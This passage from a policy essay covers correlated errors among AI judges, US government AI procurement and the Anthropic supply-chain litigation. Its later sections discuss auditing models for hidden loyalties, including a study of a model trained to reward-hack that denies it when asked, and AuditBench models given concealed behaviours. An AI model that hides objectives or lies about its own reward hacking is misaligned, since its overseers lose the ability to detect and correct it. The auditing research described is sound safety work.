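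*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a milder preference with a different method. Four families of open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) compared pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and this familiarity statistically accounted for about 60 percent of the preference. The models date from around 2024 and were poor judges, since swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner more than half the time. I would not expect the exact figures to hold for newer models, but the experiment suggests that a judge can prefer answers from its own family for reasons that have little to do with their quality. This would be a problem for an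 auditor who uses a model to grade letters written by an agency's model from the same family.

*Great Models Think Alike* also found that more accurate models share more mistakes than chance would explain. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the increase. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found using a different method, but the evidence is not entirely separate because both teams used models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, whereas most audit work consists of reading documents and writing about them.

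### Panels from several vendors

A natural response is to have several models from different companies vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with those of 100 people on each item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives the equivalent number of independent votes for a panel of k models with average error correlation r. Here that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models at the same average correlation would barely help, because the formula levels off at 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

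All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time, well short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would provide. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less so. By the same measure, the annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. However, an "error" here means only disagreement with the majority of the 100 people, who were badly split on a third of the items.

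In two of Kohli's three datasets the best single model clearly beat the panel, and in the third they were level. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports the same for a panel of five judges. On questions about Colombian law, which are closer to government work, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent right and the best single model 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting did not reliably select it, because the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because an office cannot know which model is best on its own files until it has graded some of them.

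Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

Using a second vendor helps less than one might hope. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between models' errors in a pool of 15 models from nine companies that were current in mid-2026. It averaged 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If both systems are wrong on 10 percent of claims, the formula, using the larger gap, gives about 58 joint misses per 1,000 claims with one vendor and 51 with two. An auditor who stayed with the agency's vendor but found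 a tool with half the error rate would reduce joint misses to about 40, though the real gain might be smaller because more accurate models tend to share more errors.

Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 15 open-weight models from five families. They used statistical probes to read each model's verdicts on the same statements from its internal activity, then counted joint misses, in which both models in a pair accepted a false statement. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the rate of joint misses only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint misses, and the accuracy of the two models accounted for the rest. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the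 choice of pair mattered much more than whether the two models were from the same family.

These comparisons are between different models, but ClaimSort and AuditLens run on the same base model, as do the two sides at Veterans Affairs when both use Copilot Chat. The closest published figure for systems that share a model may be the 97 percent agreement between the two related Llama models. Switching one system in such a pair to a different model could make a big difference to how often they make the same mistakes.

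Some recent evidence does favor diversity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose panels of models by measuring how differently the models write. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program, which stores two texts in less space together than separately if they share patterns. They used the results to calculate a distance between each pair of models, after removing the effects of text length and character frequency. Pairs that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, though the association was modest. Under majority vote, five-model panels chosen for distance gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. The method requires only the models' answers, so an audit office with query-only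 access could use it to draw up a shortlist.

The rate at which three or more models are all wrong at once cannot be calculated from the correlations between each pair. Chen gave 67 models from 21 companies 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3 percent. When Chen had models write out their answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, all the models in the pool failed on the same 12.7 percent of questions. An office that adds a third or fourth tool therefore needs to count the cases where all its tools fail.

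### Planting errors in test files

None of these experiments used benefit claims or hospital records, and pairs of models vary so widely that published averages are a poor guide to any particular pair. An audit office could make test files with known answers and measure how often both models in its own pair miss the same error.

The easiest experiment is to take decided cases, change some correct decisions into wrong ones and see how many the audit tool flags. The office can do this without the agency's help. But ClaimSort didn't make those mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether the two systems go wrong on the same claims.

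It is better to plant the difficulty in the evidence and let ClaimSort make its own mistakes. The auditors copy some closed files, remove the names and establish the correct decision from the original records. Then they add traps, such as a payslip that lists holiday pay under an unusual heading, or two documents with conflicting dates, and work out what the right decision would now be. Both systems decide every file separately. With 400 files, the results might look like this:

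| | AuditLens right | AuditLens wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimSort right | 342 | 18 |
| ClaimSort wrong | 18 | 22 |

ClaimSort and AuditLens are each wrong on 40 of the 400 files, so each is 90 percent accurate. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 4 of the same files. They are both wrong on 22, a correlation between their errors of r = 0.5. AuditLens caught the other 18 of ClaimSort's 40 errors and raised 18 false alarms. Before buying a checking tool, the office can run several candidates on the same files and choose the one that shares the fewest errors with ClaimSort, which may not be the most accurate one. If people check the tool's output, they should also take part in the test, without knowing which files contain traps.

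Small samples leave a lot of doubt about how often models fail together. Chen calculated exact confidence limits for the share of questions that every model got wrong, and the 17 failures in 330 problems were compatible with a true rate from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Twenty-two joint misses in 400 files would leave a similar range. An office that found none in 300 files could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1 percent, which in a programme with 100,000 claims a year might still mean as many as 1,000 wrong decisions that nobody flags. The test files also contain far more traps than ordinary claims do, so to estimate the rate in real work, the office has to know how common each kind of trap is or have staff redo a random sample of real claims from the original records.

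That sample should include claims on which the two systems agreed. Staff naturally spend their time on the disagreements, but any error that both systems missed will be among the agreements. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8 and 37 percent of the statements that two models both accepted were false on three of the datasets.

The same researchers describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both systems about a statement and its opposite, for example that an applicant's holiday pay counts as wages and that it does not. A system that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so if both systems do this, they must share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 but misses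 the other 4, because consistently accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one looks the same as answering correctly. The method therefore gives only a minimum count of shared errors, and a system that rarely contradicts itself can score close to zero while still sharing many errors with the other. It also requires statements with exact opposites, so it suits eligibility rules better than summaries of medical visits.

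The most serious limit of planted errors is that people can plant only the mistakes they think of. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson suggested that mistakes which several programmers are likely to make are also likely to escape whoever writes the test data. They cited an experiment with eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the joint failures. The risk is greater if auditors have a language model write the planted errors, as supporters of AI auditing propose, because a model that misreads a kind of payslip may well supply the wrong answer key for it. Files based on real complaints and successful appeals would help, since those errors came to light without either system. Even so, planted errors are unlikely to reveal a behavior that someone has hidden in a model and restricted to rare cases.

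To run the test, the office also needs the agency's cooperation or a legal right to run files through the agency's system, preferably on a separate copy so that the agency doesn't pay invented claimants. The office has to repeat the test with new files whenever the vendor retrains the base model, because retraining may change the error rates and their correlation.

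## The US government's few AI suppliers and the exclusion of Anthropic

After an audit office finds a checking model that shares few errors with the agency's model, it still has to buy the model and keep access to it. In the US government, purchase and access often depend on the General Services Administration (GSA), an executive-branch agency that negotiates shared contracts for other federal offices. In February 2026, the president ordered every agency to stop using products from Anthropic, a leading supplier. The lawsuits that followed tested how far the executive can control which models federal offices use.

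### One price list for three branches

GSA negotiates technology discounts through its OneGov programme. In August 2025 it offered OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), and six days later it announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude (GSA, 2025). Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes agencies as having come to depend on these introductory prices. When the offers ran out in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began charging by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes.

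| | August 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50 percent off usage, for 27 months |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40 percent off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | same price, due to end on 15 November |

Oversight bodies can use these agreements too. CDO Magazine's *After OpenAI, GSA Strikes $1 Government-Wide AI Deal with Anthropic* (2025) noted that OpenAI's first deal covered only the executive branch. That branch includes inspectors general. Anthropic's deal was also open to Congress and the courts, as is OpenAI's new one, which GSA has extended to state, local and tribal governments as well. However, GSA's announcements of Anthropic's deal and OpenAI's new one do not name any inspector general, court or congressional office that signed up.

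It is also unclear how independently of the executive the other branches buy AI. GSA told them to get Claude through their own contracting arrangements, on terms GSA had negotiated. But according to a purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, all three branches could get the $1 offer only through Carahsoft's GSA Schedule, a standing price list that GSA administers. If the guide was right, a court that wanted the $1 price had to order from a list run by the executive.

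GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can use several companies' models. The platform was initially free but no longer is. It makes models easy to compare, which is useful to auditors, but if GSA removed a model, every office that relied on the platform for that model would lose access at the same time.

Cloud companies invest in the model makers and also sell them computing power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a polemical paper on the industry's finances, describes two blocs: Microsoft backs OpenAI, with a reported investment of about $13 billion, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic, with $8 billion from Amazon alone. An agency and an auditor may therefore depend on overlapping owners even if they buy different models through different cloud marketplaces.

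### What the figures on concentration leave out

The best public count is the inventory of AI uses that agencies report to the White House. Copilot appears in 102 of the 3,611 entries for 2025 (2.8 percent) and Claude in 25 (0.7 percent). These low shares don't show that supply is spread out, because one entry can be a pilot with five users or a chatbot for a whole department, and an entry that names a product often leaves out the underlying model. A count by product name would treat Copilot and ChatGPT as unrelated, even though Microsoft originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models.

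Contract data show little about how much the government uses each company's AI. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. Those amounts are ceilings, so they don't show what the department spent. Spending was an even worse guide to civilian use while a whole agency paid $1 for access. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees, but that figure counts everyone allowed to use the tools, whether or not they do.

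The evidence indicates that a few companies supply the general-purpose models offered to most federal offices. It is not enough to estimate market shares or how often an agency and its own auditor use the same model. To measure that overlap, someone would have to record the base model, version, cloud and reseller behind each tool that either one uses.

Government buyers may not learn enough about an AI product by asking its vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a questionnaire of 23 open-ended questions that more than 300 US public bodies, mainly state and local, use to vet AI products. The researchers read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that buyers needed, partly because many vendors treated the form as marketing and feared revealing secrets or creating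 legal risk. The researchers still found the forms useful for starting a conversation.

### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War by its leaders, first used Claude for military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials that the department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. These dates come from the appeals court's later opinion, as summarised in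 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 27 February President Trump posted that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" its use of Anthropic's technology, the Maryland radio station WFMD reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

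An under secretary, Emil Michael, set out the department's reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses and could "alter system guardrails and model weights". An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which led Michael to doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Press reports in the court record connect this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and to the contractor Palantir. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

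Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor came from a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. It objected that the new term would let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department wanted to do neither. If so, the prohibitions would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use the models.

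The department had reason to worry about depending on a supplier, and an auditor has the same worry, because retraining can change a model without the customer noticing. But if the department disliked the supplier's terms, it could have ended the contract and bought from another company. The label went further by also controlling what other companies could use.

### Two statutes, two courts

The government had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its decisions under them in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a defence procurement statute with a fairly narrow definition of supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation under that statute, along with the wider ban, in a federal trial court in California. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and has a broader definition. Congress assigned review of decisions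 under it to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California stopped the administration from enforcing the ban while the case went on. On 8 April three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict. The two rulings meant that Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could keep selling to civilian agencies.

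The final rulings went the same way. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She called the government's record "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

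The judges disagreed mainly over the meaning of "manipulate". Under the 2018 law, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not avoid new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, noted that the statute lists "manipulate" beside words like "sabotage". She concluded that it means deliberate subversion, which does not include a contractor openly enforcing restrictions in its contract. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

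I think Henderson's reading is better. Every company that sells a leading model retrains it, so under the majority's definition any of them could count as a risk for insisting on a term the government dislikes. The majority's best reply is that courts are poorly suited to telling a military department how much doubt about its software to accept.

The two courts also differed over free speech. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals majority agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The majority also excused the department for notifying Anthropic only after excluding it, because the company had by then argued its case to the Secretary and lost. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower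 statute, so both rulings can stand, although Anthropic disputes that.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling confers "virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to take it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

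At the end of 2026, one department of the executive branch treats Claude as a danger to national security, while GSA has a new agreement, signed on 27 October, to sell it to federal agencies at a discount.

### Did the order reach the auditors?

As worded, the president's order covered inspectors general, because their offices are part of the agencies he addressed. It did not cover Congress, its audit office (GAO) or the courts, because a president cannot give orders to the other branches. It is unclear whether any inspector general's office had to give up Claude. Judge Lin blocked the general ban about a month after the president announced it, and many offices were probably using other products. The inspectors at Veterans Affairs, for example, used Copilot Chat.

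The surviving designation applies to the Pentagon's information systems. The Pentagon's inspector general audits the department, and if that office uses the department's systems for its work, it cannot use Claude there either. The 2018 law gives heads of other executive agencies the same kind of power, which is presumably what "and others" refers to in Anthropic's petition. By excluding a supplier, a department head could therefore take away a tool that the department's inspector general relies on, even if the decision doesn't mention the inspector general.

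Inspectors general have some defence because the Inspector General Act lets them make their own contracts for services. That helps only if their offices can also run the AI tools on computers their departments do not control.

The executive could also affect Congress and the courts indirectly. If GSA dropped a company from its price list, offices in the other branches would have to negotiate alone and would probably pay more. The ban on defence contractors could have had a larger effect. Suppose the firm behind AuditLens, the invented audit tool from earlier, builds it on Claude and also sells software to the Pentagon. Under the original ban, the firm would have had to drop either Claude or the Pentagon. If it dropped Claude, every AuditLens customer would have lost the model, including a congressional auditor whom the president cannot command. Google is both a Pentagon contractor and one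 of Anthropic's backers, so a ban on "any business", applied literally, might have disrupted the supply of Claude to everyone.

That did not happen, and by April contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. There is also no sign that the administration had auditors in mind. But an executive decision can remove a tool from those who audit the executive, directly for inspectors general and through suppliers for other auditors.

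The courts might not help an auditor who loses access to a model. Anthropic won in California partly because the government had retaliated against it for its speech. An auditor has no such claim and might have to rely on the vendor to sue. When the appeals judges weighed the harms in April, they considered the company's financial harm. A vendor may not sue at all if it would rather keep its other government contracts.

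An inspector's office that lost its AI tool could subscribe to another chatbot in a day, and it would keep its subpoena power and access to records. Testing whether the replacement misses the same problems as the other AI systems would take longer. Losing the tool halfway through an audit would be worse, because the two halves would then rest on different models.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

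The International Criminal Court has already had to deal with American control over its software. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of US and Israeli nationals. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

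The order on Anthropic required customers to stop using a supplier, while sanctions forbid American suppliers to serve a particular customer. An American inspector general is mainly exposed to orders like the one on Anthropic. A foreign audit office or court is exposed to sanctions, and it has little means of resisting them because it has no vote in Congress and little standing in American politics.

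The court's remedy also applies only partly to AI. OpenDesk replaces email, documents and file sharing, which have mature open-source substitutes that staff can learn to use. A language model is harder to replace because substitutes differ in quality and in the mistakes they make. Moving an institution's files also takes time, so it is best done before a dispute starts.

### Better contract terms

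The easiest remedy is to write better contracts. An April 2025 White House memo on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to guard against lock-in, for instance through terms that let them take their data to another vendor. GSA added a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, after two rounds of public comment. The first draft, in March, would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, a term Anthropic had refused, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026). By June GSA had pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

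The most useful part of the final clause for an auditor is the requirement that vendors tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes a model more biased, less truthful or less well guarded (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). These notices provide part of the change log that an auditor needs. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*), so a click-through licence cannot cancel the requirement.

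The clause has gaps. The vendor decides whether a change is material, and it may not know that a harmless-looking update has changed how the model reads payslips. Notices presumably go to the office that holds the contract, so an inspector general would have to ask the agency for notices about the agency's own system. The clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time, even if the model has no fault. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems. An agency needs to be able to switch off a faulty model quickly, but an audit office should ask for a separate term that lets only the audit office suspend the service it uses.

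The clause also leaves some room to pressure vendors over what their models produce. It lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation could not define that phrase. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

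### A second supplier

An office can also keep contracts with two vendors, so that it can switch if an order or a price rise makes one unavailable or too expensive. This protects access more than accuracy, since models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

The change in pricing makes a second supplier more expensive to use. At $1 per agency, an extra model cost almost nothing. Under usage pricing, an office that runs every file through two similarly priced models pays about twice as much as it would for one. Wilkinson cites Gartner analysts who say usage costs are hard to predict, which is awkward for an audit office with a fixed budget. Running the second model on only one file in ten would raise the bill by about a tenth and still keep that model's prompts and test results up to date. Neither of the new agreements has a minimum purchase, so an office could use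 a second model this sparingly.

Both vendors still have to deal with the same government. If Henderson's warning is right, the second vendor may accept any term the executive asks for. Purchases from either vendor through GSA also depend on the same price list.

### Open weights and public models

An office could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Grogan argues that this is the safest arrangement for a government, because a vendor cannot withdraw a model that the government already holds. An auditor that holds its own copy has the same protection. The model also stays the same until the office changes it, so a test result from January still applies in June. The auditor can inspect the weights too, though usually not the training data.

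The office then has to pay for hardware and the people to run it. DeepSeek's V3 model, which Grogan describes, has 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation, but all of them have to be in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which requires several data-centre chips. Smaller models are cheaper but make more mistakes. The best closed models are still ahead of the open ones, so Grogan's claim that open models have caught up with commercial ones is too strong. An auditor who uses a weaker model to gain independence will miss more of the agency's errors.

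Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, which also raises a legal problem because GSA's clause restricts foreign control over the models that vendors supply. The clause relaxes the requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, but models with only open weights do not get the same exception. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to an earlier draft, partly because it could exclude open-source AI.

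Holding a model's weights also gives only limited protection. A president's order binds the officials who use a model, wherever it runs. An inspector general's staff could technically keep using a forbidden model on their own machine, but they would be defying the order. A local copy protects GAO or a court much better, because the order does not bind them.

Public institutions have started to build models themselves. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and code, so Apertus appears to fit GSA's definition of a fully open model. In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for education and research, set out to build GPT-NL with government funding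 and lawfully obtained data.

Such models let an auditor examine what went into their training, which commercial suppliers normally do not allow. But they are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and their builders cannot match what the large companies spend on each new version. A ministry usually funds them and can cut that funding. An audit office that relied on a public model would need its parliament to fund the work for several years at a time, or it would again depend on the executive for its tools.

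## Testing the models every branch uses for hidden loyalties

A federal office could have access to a model for years without learning whether the model favours someone. In 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, proposed that Congress set up its own evaluator to find out. FAI worries most that a model used by both agencies and congressional offices could have a hidden loyalty to the president or another senior official.

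FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* would place the evaluator in either GAO (Congress's audit office) or a new body with similar protection from the executive. In the newsletter version, Dillingham and colleagues suggest an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In both versions, a statute would let the evaluator test the models government uses, including ordinary commercial ones. The evaluator would try to get them to put an official above the law, then report the results to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

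The argument is that all the branches use the same few models, and the only government bodies equipped to test them belong to the executive. The executive also has great power over the companies that make the models, so it could obtain one with a hidden loyalty to itself, and it has little reason to test for such a loyalty.

### Whether everyone uses the same model

Congressional staff mostly use ordinary commercial chatbots, so a hidden loyalty in one of those would reach people whose job is to check the executive. This is true even if we don't know exactly how many offices use each model. The loyalty might affect which policy option comes first in a list, or which facts a summary leaves out.

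Dillingham and colleagues conclude that outside researchers can start testing now, because a test of the public product is also a test of what many officials use. That holds only if the officials get the same model. A company may supply an agency with a special version, or the agency may add standing instructions that change how the model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on which FAI draws, recommend regularly checking that the model in use has the same digital fingerprint as the approved copy. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Before drawing conclusions about a particular agency's system, an evaluator would need to confirm that the fingerprints match and see the standing instructions.

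### The executive's own testers

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and took its new name in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

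In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so it sees more than an ordinary customer does. But Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) explains that the agreements build on earlier voluntary ones and depend on companies sharing information. The tests concern national-security capabilities and risks, and NIST's announcement does not mention testing for hidden loyalties.

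The center's independence has weakened since then. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In October the White House was planning to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, according to a press report cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some observers quoted by ABC News see an advantage, because officials closer to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money.

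The center's findings are also harder to obtain. In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. His letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), asked them to let the center publish its research where possible. ABC News overstated the change in November when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models released since mid-June, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. But to judge whether a model is loyal to an American official, Congress would mainly need results for the American models that federal offices use.

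The National Security Agency (NSA) also tests models. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, its director helps set a classified standard for advanced cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this double role and proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These assessors could catch the NSA's technical errors, but they would not solve FAI's problem, because the Defense Department would choose them and already has contracts with them. The rules are also hard to examine, because the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

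FAI is therefore right about the US government's own testers. Outside the government, researchers can query any commercial model, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models jointly with the center. But neither the researchers nor the institute can compel an American company to show more than it wants to.

### Leverage and motive

The executive's leverage over the companies is the best-supported part of the argument. The executive has powers over contracts, chip exports and antitrust, and it grants the security authorisations that a product needs before agencies can buy it. FAI cites a precedent from the pandemic, when Biden officials pressed social media platforms to remove posts the officials considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without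 deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

FAI adds that officials may not have to ask. A company that depends on an agency's opinion of its model has reason to guess what the agency would like. The testing itself could also reveal what the agency prefers. NIST gives "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the center's agreements. Most of these improvements are presumably security fixes, but an official could use the same meetings to complain about how a model describes the administration.

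The government's exclusion of Anthropic shows how much a company can lose by refusing. But Anthropic did refuse, publicly, over a written contract term. An official who wanted a hidden loyalty would need a company's engineers to build it and keep quiet, and any one of them could expose the request. It seems more likely that a company would add favouritism unprompted, to please officials, than that an official would secretly order it.

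FAI goes too far in claiming that people in the executive have "no such incentive" to look for a loyalty to themselves, because the executive contains people with different interests. A new president would want to find a loyalty to the previous one, and military officers would not want targeting software that protects a politician. Still, officials whom the president can dismiss have little to gain from reporting a model that favours the president. If the results are classified, nobody outside the executive can tell whether the test was run, which is a good reason to have a second tester there even if everyone inside is honest.

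### The search for a planted objective

For evidence on whether such a tester could find a loyalty, FAI relies on the planted-goal experiment mentioned earlier, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Four teams searched for the goal without knowing what it was. The model had learned to exploit the scoring system used in its training, a behaviour called reward hacking, and did not disclose this when asked.

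Of the four teams, only the one limited to queries failed. That team could learn nothing from the model's denials, because a model with no hidden objective would also deny having one. The team had to guess what the objective might be, think of a situation that would bring it out, and then recognise an odd answer as a sign of it. The other teams could look for clues in the training data about what the model had learned.

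One team's failure is weak evidence that auditors need inside access, though, because that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The experiment does show that auditors with inside access can find a hidden objective.

### What newer methods find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams so they could repeat the search many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

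| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best query tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and the second-best query tool | 53.2% |
| Chat and the third-best query tool | 51.6% |

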